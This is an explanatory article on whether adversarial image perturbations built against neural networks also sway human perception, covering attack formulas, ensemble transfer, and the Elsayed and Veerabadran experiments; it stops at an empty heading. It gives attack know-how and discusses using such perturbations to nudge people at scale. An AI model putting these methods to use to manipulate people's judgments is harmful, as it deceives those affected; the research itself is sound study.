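# Whether human perception has adversarial examples, as neural networks do

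## What an adversarial example is, and what would count as one for a person

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a classifier misclassify it. In the best-known cases, a program slightly shifts the colour values of a photograph. A person sees the same picture as before, but an image-recognition network that had named the object correctly now names something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

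For several years, most researchers assumed that these changes do not affect people. Since 2018, several groups have tested this assumption by showing altered images to volunteers, and have reported effects ranging from barely measurable to very large. Whether any of these images is an adversarial example for a person depends on how it was made, how the term is defined, and how large a change still counts as small.

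### How a small change misleads a network

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

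When the parameters are held fixed and the image is varied instead, each pixel value has a slope, which is how steeply the loss rises or falls as that value increases slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and most methods of attack rely on it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes attacking a picture of an airplane by finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases, then changing the picture slightly in that direction.

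The standard illustration is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient, kept only the sign of each slope, and moved every value by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raised the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

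Here x is the image, y its correct class, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. The result, η, is the perturbation, which is added to the original pixel by pixel. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, here 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the sum of photograph and perturbation "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the perturbation alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

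Goodfellow and colleagues explain how tiny changes can have a large effect by considering a linear score, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n values and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. With 150,528 values and an ε of 0.007, the increase is about 1,050m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights all have the same magnitude, the typical net effect is ε·m·√n, or about 2.7m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, and they cite the success of this crude one-step method as evidence.

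Szegedy and colleagues had already compared computed and random changes to handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, so a test on people has to separate their effects.

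The panda formula is an untargeted attack, because it pushes the image away from the right answer without choosing which wrong answer replaces it. A targeted attack chooses the wrong answer in advance, the target class t, and lowers the loss for t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula as x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t)), where L is the loss and x′ is the altered image. Both versions take a single step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the one-step method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. Taking many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and trimming any change that exceeds the budget, gives better results. The main experiments on people use repeated steps of this kind.

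### Attacking a system from outside

Computing a gradient requires full access to the network's parameters. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's answers. Only black-box attacks are possible on a person, because nobody can calculate how making a pixel slightly redder would affect whether the person answers "dog".

The lack of a usable gradient does not make a system safe. OpenAI offers a thought experiment in which a network stops reporting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output the same, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but every image that fooled the network before still fools it. Similarly, a volunteer who presses a button marked "dog" gives an attacker no gradient, but that is not evidence that the volunteer's perception is robust.

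Attackers who cannot search or differentiate a system directly can work on a surrogate model instead. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) fed chosen inputs to a target network, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples against the substitute. The target, which the company MetaMind hosted remotely, misclassified 84.24% of these examples.

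The method works because of transfer, which is when a perturbation made using one system also fools another. Transfer is common but inconsistent. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' comparisons, a small network misclassified every image of a digit that had been altered to fool it, and a similar network with half as many units per layer misclassified 20.3% of them. Somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in the second network. Perturbations also transfer between quite different kinds of model, such as the support vector machines and decision trees in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016).

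Whether an adversarial example transfers from one system to another seems to depend on how similar the two are. Papernot and colleagues observed that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites later work that found similar perturbations across related architectures. An image made to fool several networks at once, as an ensemble, is more likely to fool another, because the perturbation cannot depend on the quirks of one network. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied on this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, where they treated the human viewer as another system to which the attack might transfer.

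In such an experiment, the person is represented by a network, or an ensemble of networks, trained on labelled photographs rather than on the volunteers' answers. If a perturbation has no effect on people, it is therefore unclear whether people are robust or the network is too unlike them to reveal their weak points. For the same reason, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) describe their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*.

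### What the definition requires

OpenAI defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Elsayed and colleagues adopt this definition and correct two common misreadings, either of which would settle the question about people without an experiment.

An adversarial example causes a system to make a mistake, meaning that its answer differs from the correct one, not merely from human opinion. For example, if a program has to decide whether numbers are prime, arithmetic determines the right answer, and a person guessing in a hurry would be a poor standard. If adversarial examples were defined as inputs on which a system departs from human judgment, no person could ever fall for one, because whatever people answered would be correct.

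An adversarial example also does not have to be invisible. A change that leads someone to see a cat instead of a dog has altered what that person perceives, so no change could both fool a person and be imperceptible to them.

It is easy to include both conditions in a definition without noticing, because they usually cause no problems in machine learning. Papernot and colleagues included them when they described altered inputs that look unmodified to human observers, who still classify them correctly. Papernot later co-authored a paper with Elsayed that drops both conditions.

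A mistake about a photograph is harder to define than a mistake about prime numbers. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label people give the clean image as correct, and assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the correct label. This definition still relies on human opinion, but only about the unaltered image, so a person can be wrong by labeling the altered image differently. The assumption is reasonable for faint perturbations but less so for larger ones, which is a problem for later experiments that use stronger perturbations.

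### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers state the budget in one of two norms, which reduce a long list of changes to a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. An L∞ budget of 16 levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, lets each red, green and blue value rise or fall by at most 16. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

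Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used L∞ budgets from 2 to 16 levels when viewers had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues used 32 for most of their images. Gaziv and colleagues used an L2 budget of up to 30, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The 30 and the 32 can't be compared directly because they use different norms and different pixel scales.

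L2 and L∞ budgets can be compared using the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value. It equals the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. A 224 × 224 × 3 image has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, so an L2 budget of 30 allows a root-mean-square change of 30/388 = 0.077, or about 20 levels out of 255. An L∞ budget of 16 levels allows a root-mean-square change of at most 16 levels, reached only if every value changes by the full 16.

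| Experiment | Stated budget | Root-mean-square change, at most | Same change as an L2 distance (224 × 224 × 3, values 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | L∞, 2 levels | 2 levels | 3 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest in unhurried viewing | L∞, 16 levels | 16 levels | 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2, 30 | about 20 levels | 30 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, most images | L∞, 32 levels | 32 levels | 49 |

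On average, then, the L2 budget of 30 falls between the L∞ budgets of 16 and 32. But an L∞ budget caps the change to each pixel, whereas an L2 budget lets an attacker change some regions more by changing others less, so changes with the same average size can differ in visibility. With an L2 budget of 30, an attacker could turn 300 pixels from pure black to pure white and leave the other 49,876 alone, or change a quarter of the picture by about 40 levels.

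Two ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the image collection behind most of this work, are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, so a perturbation budget of 30 covers a little under a quarter of that distance. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of size 30 do not disturb human recognition. Much smaller perturbations can fool networks. In Szegedy and colleagues' work, the perturbations that made the network AlexNet label many different pictures "ostrich" had an average root-mean-square size of 0.0065, less than two levels out of 255.

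### Four questions to put to each experiment

Most of the experiments use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of the offered answers even if none fits. Random guessing would score 50% with two answers and about 11% with nine. These baselines hold only if the experimenters perturb images toward each answer equally often, since otherwise a general preference for answering "dog" would look like an effect.

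A score can be reliably above chance but only slightly above it. Over 10,000 independent two-way choices, luck typically shifts the result by about half a percentage point, so 52% would be strong evidence of some influence, even though it is only two more answers per hundred than guessing would give. A forced choice also doesn't show what someone saw. Veerabadran and colleagues asked, for example, which of two altered pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, and a participant can favor one while seeing only an omelette in each.

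With that in mind, four questions bring out what an experiment has established.

1. Does the change push people toward a chosen answer? Fog on a window also causes errors. If people drift toward the particular class that the perturbation aimed at, the perturbation carries information about that class and has done more than spoil the picture.
2. Does it beat a matched control? A common control is the same perturbation flipped upside down or mirrored before it goes onto the image. Its size and texture stay the same, but it no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that had no part in making the perturbations, the originals in Elsayed and colleagues succeeded 57% to 89% of the time and the flipped ones at most about 1.5%.
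3. Is it class-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays what it was? If the computer has in effect drawn a cat, people who say "cat" are right.
4. Does it last under unhurried viewing? People who see a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, misjudge some unaltered photographs too. An effect that disappears on a longer look is a fact about glances.

The requirement that a perturbation preserve an image's class conflicts with the requirement that its effect last. Elsayed and colleagues judge whether the class is preserved by what people say when they have no time limit. By that standard, a perturbation that made unhurried viewers call a dog a cat would count as changing the image's class rather than fooling the viewers. A lasting effect can therefore qualify only if it shifts people's preferences without changing the category they report, unless someone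 finds a better source of truth than human labelling. Elsayed and colleagues call that a difficult problem and leave it to future work.

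## Images built against many networks and seen at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues had no gradient for the human visual system, so they altered images to fool ten networks at once and showed the images to people. To make the networks and the people more alike, they blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye blurs a scene and limited people to a glance of 63 or 71 milliseconds. Participants made somewhat more errors on the altered images, and when neither available answer was right, they tended to pick the one the perturbation aimed at.

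### How they made the images

ImageNet sorts its photographs into 1,000 classes, many of them too specific for most people, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Elsayed and colleagues combined some of the classes into six broad ones, arranged in pairs: cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" is then the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds. Veerabadran and colleagues count 120 dog breeds in ImageNet, so an attack aimed at "dog" can raise the probabilities of whichever breeds are easiest to shift.

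The ten networks came from six designs. The attack works on a combined probability, which is the geometric mean of the ten networks' probabilities for the target class, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add to one. A low probability from one network lowers a geometric mean far more than it lowers an ordinary average. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45, but the geometric mean is 0.03, or about 0.09 after rescaling. The combined probability can get close to one only if every network moves toward the target.

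*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), a set of slides for a talk on the experiment, illustrates how attacking more networks helps an altered image fool others. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered one photograph of a cat so that networks would label it a dog, attacking one network, then five, then ten. They tested each version on two networks not used in the attack. The image made with one network fooled neither, the image made with five fooled one, and the image made with ten fooled both.

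An earlier draft of Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, reports that the picture also looks more like a dog to people as the number of networks grows. The draft cautions that the perturbation may be getting better at fooling people, or the picture may simply be getting closer to a real picture of a dog.

The blurring layer imitates human vision, which resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Participants sat 61 centimetres from a picture 15.24 centimetres wide, so when they looked at its centre, the middle of each edge was about 7 degrees away and each corner about 10 degrees. An ordinary network receives the whole picture equally sharp, so an attack on it could place fine detail near the edges, where no participant would notice it.

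Elsayed and colleagues therefore put a layer in front of each network that imitates the retina. The layer makes several copies of the picture, each blurred by a different amount, and mixes them pixel by pixel so that the blur increases with distance from the centre. They set the amount of blur using measurements of the macaque visual system. The attack can compute gradients through this layer as it does through the rest of the network, so it gains nothing from detail that the blur removes.

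The attack then repeats a targeted step many times:

xₙ = clip(xₙ₋₁ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ₋₁, t)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

Here x₀ is the original picture, xₙ is the picture after n steps, and t is the target class. The loss J is minus the logarithm of the combined probability of t. The step size α is 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. If a value has moved more than ε from its original, the clip operation returns it to the nearest permitted value.

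The table works through one step, partway through a run, for three colour values and a budget of 32. The numbers are made up.

| Original value | Value before the step | Slope of the loss | Value after moving 2 levels | Permitted range | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | +0.003 | 108 | 88 to 152 | 108 |
| 87 | 91 | −0.0001 | 93 | 55 to 119 | 93 |
| 200 | 232 | −0.02 | 234 | 168 to 232 | 232 |

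In the top row the loss rises as the value rises, so the attack lowers the value. In the middle row the loss falls as the value rises, so the attack raises it. One of these slopes is 30 times as steep as the other, but both values move by 2 levels because the formula keeps only the slope's sign. The value in the bottom row had already reached the limit of its budget, which takes 16 moves in the same direction, so clipping cancels the step.

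If no pixel value had changed by the limit, ε, by the end of a run, Elsayed and colleagues scaled the perturbation up until its largest change equalled ε. Every perturbation with the same ε therefore had the same L∞ size. They also compressed the pixel values of the original photographs into the range from 40 to 215, so they could add or subtract up to 40 levels without leaving the 0 to 255 range.

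For the main test, the researchers started from photographs that all ten networks classified correctly, and kept an altered version only if all ten assigned it to the target class. The results therefore concern perturbations that work unusually well on networks, not a random sample of what the method produces. The researchers also removed photographs in which overall colour or brightness revealed the answer. Most pictures with large green lawns, for example, were of dogs.

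### What the participants did

Thirty-eight people from the research team's institution took part, none of whom were involved in the team's projects. In each trial, a participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen for half a second to a second. The picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten random high-contrast patterns for 20 milliseconds each. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials, and each session used only one pair of classes.

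The short exposure had two purposes. People who can study a photograph of a cat almost always identify it correctly, so a weak influence toward the wrong answer would not show up in their responses. After a glance, they are sometimes unsure, and the same influence can change some of their answers. A short exposure also leaves little time for feedback within the brain, which makes human vision more like the networks in the experiment, where signals run in only one direction.

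Four kinds of trial separate the possible causes of an error.

| Condition | What appeared on the screen | Budget | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A photograph of one of the two classes | None | Errors due to the short exposure alone |
| Perturbed | The photograph with a perturbation toward the other class | 32 levels | The effect under test |
| Flipped | The photograph with that perturbation upside down | 32 levels | Errors due to adding texture of the same strength |
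| "False" | A photograph of something else, perturbed toward one of the two classes | 40 levels | Whether the perturbation steers a choice between two wrong answers |

The flipped copy is the matched control. The "false" condition goes further by removing the correct answer. A participant might see an airplane altered toward "dog" or "cat" and have to choose between those two answers. Both are wrong, so the perturbation can only affect which error the participant makes. Elsayed and colleagues targeted each class equally often, so chance performance is 50%. For this condition, they relaxed the selection rule and kept images that fooled at least seven of the ten networks.

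### What the participants answered

In the "false" condition, participants chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. Perturbations computed entirely from networks therefore gave people some information about the target class. However, participants in these trials had little other information to use, and because they had to choose one of the two classes, they may have answered "dog" without seeing a dog.

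Participants also made more mistakes on perturbed images when the correct answer was available. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on perturbed images than on images with the perturbation flipped. If each person were equally likely to score better on either kind of image, a count of 29 or more would occur about once in 17,000 experiments, and a count of 22 or more about once in eleven. The second count alone is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation reduces accuracy more than its flipped copy does.

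A head count ignores how much each person's accuracy changed, and the averages are stronger evidence. Across all trials, accuracy was lower on perturbed images than on flipped ones for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage. Chance alone would produce differences this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments (p < 0.001). Although spiders and snakes had shown the strongest effect in the "false" condition, the evidence for them here was borderline (p = 0.05), perhaps partly because this pair had the fewest participants (24, compared with 35 and 32 for the others).

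Elsayed and colleagues also timed the answers. In the "false" condition, participants answered fastest for spiders and snakes, then for cats and dogs, then for broccoli and cabbage. The perturbation's success followed the same order, and they suggest that people felt more confident when it worked better. The three averages fall almost exactly on a straight line, but with only three pairs, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. Elsayed and colleagues report the same tendency within pairs, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

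When the correct answer was available, the perturbation seemed to slow participants down rather than speed them up. They took longer on average over perturbed images than over clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that traces of the target class may compete with the features of the real animal or vegetable, whereas an airplane has no features that support either answer, but they did not test this.

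Five years later, Veerabadran, Elsayed and most of the original team reanalysed the data and published the result as Experiment 1 of their 2023 paper. They pooled the three pairs and compared perturbed images with flipped ones. The error rate was higher on perturbed images, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. They report a Cohen's d of 0.66, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

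This analysis appears to count some people more than once. The 38 participants contributed 91 sets of results, because many worked on two or three pairs, and the statistical test has 91 degrees of freedom. Results from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the reported interval may be somewhat too narrow. The test statistic was large (t = 4.46), so a modest correction would probably not remove the effect.

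Networks did far worse on the same kind of image. The two networks not used in the attack correctly classified 96% to 100% of the clean photographs, depending on the pair, but only 6% to 17% of the perturbed versions. In their slides, Elsayed and colleagues describe people as "much more robust" than the networks, even with the time limit.

### Steering people or hiding detail

A perturbation could raise the error rate without making a cat look any more like a dog. It might, for instance, blur the outline of the ears so that the viewer has to guess. The flipped control doesn't rule this out, because a perturbation is fitted to its photograph and can weaken the edges that identify the animal. The upside-down copy falls on other parts of the picture and may leave those edges intact.

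Elsayed and colleagues' observations support both possibilities. They noticed broken-up edges, which would remove information, but also sharper edges and altered textures, which could add features of the target class. Some perturbations made use of dark areas, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see. The researchers inspected the images informally and ran no controlled test of which changes mattered.

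With only two buttons, every mistake counts as a choice of the target class. Someone who could not make out a cat and guessed "dog" gives the same answer as someone who saw something dog-like. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection to comparing perturbed images with flipped ones. They add that perturbations of up to 32 levels are larger than usual in attacks on networks and could have hidden important regions.

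The "false" condition counters much of this objection, but the 2023 analysis does not include that condition. Hiding parts of an airplane would not by itself make people answer with whichever animal the perturbation targets, such as "dog" or "cat". The case that perturbations steer people's answers therefore depends mainly on this condition. The 4 to 9 extra errors per hundred could come partly from steering and partly from lost detail.

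Veerabadran and colleagues checked whether the perturbations had obscured detail by repeating the cat and dog test without a time limit, using 50 people recruited online. Participants still got 13.5% of the perturbed images wrong, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. That gap of 4.6 points is within the 4 to 9 points found in the timed experiment. People can't see an important part of a picture that a perturbation has covered up, however long they look, so Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may be due to obscured detail.

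The untimed result has other possible explanations. The perturbation might bias people toward the target however long they look, or it might have changed a few of the pictures so much that "dog" had become a reasonable answer. A two-choice task cannot distinguish between these explanations. The size of the gap also cannot be compared directly with the timed result, because one group worked in a laboratory with all three pairs and the other worked online with cats and dogs only. Elsayed and colleagues claim that a budget of 32 generally leaves the class unchanged for people without a time limit. That seems to hold for most of the images, but the perturbation also made untimed viewers somewhat less accurate.

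One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues suggested that cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That would cause errors on clean and flipped images too, so it doesn't explain why perturbed images caused more. It also doesn't explain the "false" condition, where the photograph showed neither animal. But the similarity does limit how far the result extends. Whenever the correct answer was available, the wrong one was closely related to it, so the experiment didn't test whether people would mistake a cat for an airplane.

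Another reviewer asked whether participants had pressed the wrong button, since the two classes swapped buttons between sessions. The published paper describes labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback. Such mistakes should also be about equally common in every condition, because perturbed, flipped and clean images appeared in random order in the same session.

### Whether the imitation retina mattered

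Elsayed and colleagues presented the retinal layer as one of three key ideas behind the experiment, along with the time limit and attacks that transfer between systems. They expected the layer to make transfer to people more likely. When Veerabadran and colleagues used such a layer in later experiments, they "could not detect a reliably strong increase" in the effect on people and concluded that the layer was not essential.

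The two findings are compatible, because the layer imitates the eye's blur, which depends on the viewer's position. In the laboratory everyone sat 61 centimetres from the screen and looked at its centre, so the researchers knew which parts of the picture would be blurred to the eye. The later participants worked at home, on screens of different sizes and at unknown distances, and had time to look directly at any part of the picture. The layer is less useful under those conditions. It may have helped in 2018, but the later result gives no reason to think it was what made the images work on people.

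### What happened on a longer look

Elsayed and colleagues' most striking examples come from brief viewing. In their slides, two of the seven people who saw a clean photograph of a dog called it a cat, compared with all seven who saw the perturbed version and one of the six who saw the flipped version. In another example, four of six people took a perturbed spider for a snake. In an email survey after the experiment, 13 people could look at that spider for as long as they wanted, and none called it a snake.

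These hand-picked images, each seen by a few people, show how strong the effect could be, not how strong it usually was. The draft opens with an exception to the pattern, a cat altered to look like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues report that the effect is strong even on a long look, and they ask but don't settle whether the picture is objectively a dog or a cat that fools people into seeing a dog. Anyone who searches can still find the cat's white whiskers and the original outline of its head.

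For most images, though, the true class remained obvious on a longer look, and the draft leaves two explanations open. One is that extra time makes people more robust, because later stages of visual processing can send signals back to earlier ones and a viewer can reason about what the picture shows. If so, networks with similar feedback might also resist adversarial examples better.

The other explanation is that the attack was too weak, because the ten networks were poor surrogates for a human brain. A perturbation computed from more brain-like models might still fool people who look for longer. In that case, people's recovery on a longer look would reflect their differences from these networks more than their robustness.

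The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it used essentially one exposure time and one kind of surrogate. A NeurIPS reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper suggested varying the exposure time, which would show how quickly the effect fades. That would still leave some doubt, because a weak perturbation could also lose its influence gradually as viewers gather more evidence of the true class. A more direct test would keep the viewing time long and change the networks used to make the images.

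## Small shifts in unhurried judgments

Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at the images for as long as they liked. In three of their experiments, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. On average, they picked the version altered toward "cat" 53% to 57% of the time. A small effect remained even when no red, green or blue value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

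### Why the participants saw two versions of one photograph

The glance experiment showed each photograph only briefly so that its content would not settle every answer. Veerabadran and colleagues instead gave both options the same content, so it could not favour either one.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a viewer compares two altered pictures of the same omelette and scores each for how cat-like it looks. Each score is the photograph's contribution plus the perturbation's. The photograph contributes −10 to both. One perturbation adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are −9.9 and −10. Neither picture comes close to looking like a cat, but the perturbations alone make the scores differ by 0.1. Because people's impressions vary from moment to moment, a difference this small would change only some of their choices about which picture looks more cat-like.

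The researchers made the perturbations by attacking an ensemble of six networks with repeated gradient steps, limiting the change to any pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels (the L∞ budget). Because participants had different screens and viewing distances, at each step the program also randomly shifted the picture, rotated it by up to 30 degrees and shrank it to as little as half its width. This favoured perturbations that still worked when the size or angle changed.

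The researchers recruited about 100 people online for each target class or pair of classes. Each person made 96 comparisons at their own pace, plus eight checks with an obvious answer, such as whether an unaltered cat or an unaltered dog was more cat-like. The task ended for anyone who failed one check (two in Experiment 4), and the researchers discarded their data. The researchers told participants to use their own perceptual judgment and said that their answers would be compared with a machine's.

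### Experiments 2, 3 and 4

Participants in Experiment 2 answered the most natural of the questions. They saw two versions of the same photograph of a cat and chose the more cat-like one. One version had been perturbed to raise the networks' score for "cat", and the other to lower it. Other participants did the same with dogs, birds or bottles. The weakness of this design is that the perturbations could have worked without carrying any information specific to cats. For example, sharpening a photograph of a cat might make it look more cat-like, and blurring it might make it look less so.

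Experiment 3 used photographs of something other than the target class, because sharpening a photograph of an omelette, for example, would not make it look more like a cat. One version of each photograph had a perturbation toward the target, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Veerabadran and colleagues consider the left-right flip a stricter control than the upside-down flip in the glance experiment, because the left and right sides of a photograph may resemble each other more than the top and bottom do.

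A flipped perturbation may still be easier or harder to see than the original once it is added to the picture. In a separate check, people found the unflipped versions more distorted, so a participant who sees no cat in either omelette might pick the one that looks odder. Veerabadran and colleagues report that perceived distortion did not explain the answers in Experiment 3, and the design of Experiment 4 addresses the problem more directly.

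In Experiment 4, both versions had a perturbation fitted to the photograph, one toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like picture in others. If the "cat" version looks odder and someone picks it 70% of the time whatever the question, that person agrees with the networks on 70% of the cat questions and 30% of the truck questions, which averages to 50%. Participants can score above 50% only if their choices change with the question.

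The other pairs were dog and bottle, sheep and chair, and elephant and clock. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds but only 7 classes of bottle, so for each image the researchers targeted equal numbers of classes from both groups, choosing at random from the larger one.

Every pair in Experiment 4 contained an animal and a manufactured object, so a perturbation that hinted at fur or straight edges might have shifted people's choices without suggesting a cat in particular. The result shows that the perturbations gave people some information about the target, but possibly nothing more specific than "animal".

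Veerabadran and colleagues also acknowledge that asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is close to nonsense. Participants may have interpreted the question in different ways. That would probably make their answers more random and the measured effect smaller, so it is unlikely to have caused the effect.

| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Choices of the targeted version (95% confidence interval, all budgets together) |
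|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53% to 55% |
| 3 | An omelette altered toward "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| 4 | An omelette altered toward "cat", and the same omelette altered toward "truck" | 389 | 55% to 57% |

### How large the effect was

The effect grew with the budget in all three experiments. It varied between target classes but was reliably above chance for each of the four classes or pairs in every experiment. Even at the smallest budget, 2 levels, the effect was statistically reliable in all three experiments after correction for multiple tests (p ≤ 0.002).

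In Experiment 4, participants chose the targeted version 52% of the time at a budget of 2 levels. If each budget had the same number of trials, an overall average of 55% to 57% implies an average of roughly 56% to 59% across the three larger budgets.

A network that was not used to make the images chose the targeted version 85.3% of the time under the same limit of 2 levels, which is 35 points above chance, compared with 2 points for people. Inattentive participants explain little of the gap, because if one answer in ten had been a random guess, a true rate of 52.2% would have appeared as 52%.

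Participants made relatively few errors when they classified a single perturbed image, even at a budget of 16 levels. The perturbations therefore preserved the image's class, as judged by people labelling without time pressure, but they still influenced people who had unlimited time. The question "which omelette looks more like a cat?" has no correct answer, so a participant who picks the targeted version has not made a mistake. The experiments show that images that are adversarial examples for the networks influence people's preferences, which is a weaker effect than fooling them.

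Elsayed and Mozer (2024) say in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The researchers suggest that people can act on perceptual signals too weak to notice or feel confident about. This would explain how people could feel they were guessing and still do slightly better than chance, though one cannot tell from the choices alone what a participant was aware of.

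Images that biased people more also tended, weakly, to bias networks more. Veerabadran and colleagues ranked the images by how strongly they biased people and by how strongly they biased a network not used in the attack. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. These figures probably understate the agreement on particular images, because each image seems to have received only about 24 human answers. But the analysis also appears to have combined all four budgets, which could have raised the correlations, because larger budgets would bias both people and networks more.

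No other group seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments. Veerabadran and colleagues ran another version of Experiment 4 with perturbations from two other sets of networks, and participants chose the targeted version 51.5% and 52.5% of the time. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) fixed image credits and added references but changed no results.

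Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with a standard network, trained only on ordinary images, had no targeted effect on the categories people reported. Their participants named a category for one picture at a time, which is a different task, so this is not a failed replication. In such a task, the photograph's own content would hide a two-point preference.

### What 52% amounts to

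An effect of two percentage points is too small to detect in a single participant. If the 96 comparisons were divided equally among the four budgets, each person made 24 at the smallest budget. A participant who guessed would choose the targeted version 12 times on average. A 52% rate would raise that to about 12.5, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 2.4.

Many choices can reveal a shift this small. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error with n independent choices is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or 0.98/√n. The margin is 0.02 when √n = 49, so it takes about 2,400 choices for a result of 52% to only just stand out from chance. The 389 participants in Experiment 4 made about 9,300 choices at the smallest budget, which reduces the margin to about one percentage point.

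If people choose the targeted version in 52% of 100,000 choices, they choose it 52,000 times, 2,000 more than expected by chance. Random variation would rarely shift the total by more than about 310. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly warn that an influence too weak to matter for any individual could be reliable across a population. They add that a program can generate perturbations automatically and aim each one at a chosen effect, so someone could use them on a very large scale.

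Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He fears that AI will allow targeted manipulation of people, and he presents the result as a reason to worry more. He showed the audience a pair of pictures with a budget of 2 levels and asked which looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the targeted picture, which would be a split of 60 to 40. That is much larger than the effect of 2 to 3 points that he reports from the experiment, but the audience voted on only one pair, and people could see how others were voting.

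The effect is reliable in forced comparisons, but it may be smaller in ordinary behaviour. Both options in the experiment had the same content, which made people as close to indifferent as possible. Most real choices are between things that differ in obvious ways, and a faint influence matters less when someone already has a preference.

A small push changes a person's choices less when they already have a strong preference. In a standard model of choice, a person compares two options, and the strength of their preference varies randomly along a bell curve. Moving this person from choosing one option 50% of the time to 52% takes a push of 0.05 standard deviations. If they already chose that option 90% of the time, the same push would add less than one percentage point. At 99%, it would add about a tenth of a point.

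The setting also differs from daily life. The participants were told what to look for, had both versions in front of them, and could not answer "neither". The checks had removed people who weren't paying attention. Someone scrolling past a photograph usually sees only one version and isn't asked how cat-like it is. Veerabadran and colleagues did not measure whether the pictures affected what people did afterwards.

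People sometimes have almost no preference between two options, such as similar products shown in similar pictures. A small shift in perception could then change their choice, but only if it affected a quality relevant to that choice. Making a picture look slightly more like a cat would rarely help sell a product, but a slight increase in apparent quality or honesty might.

### Trustworthiness and other impressions

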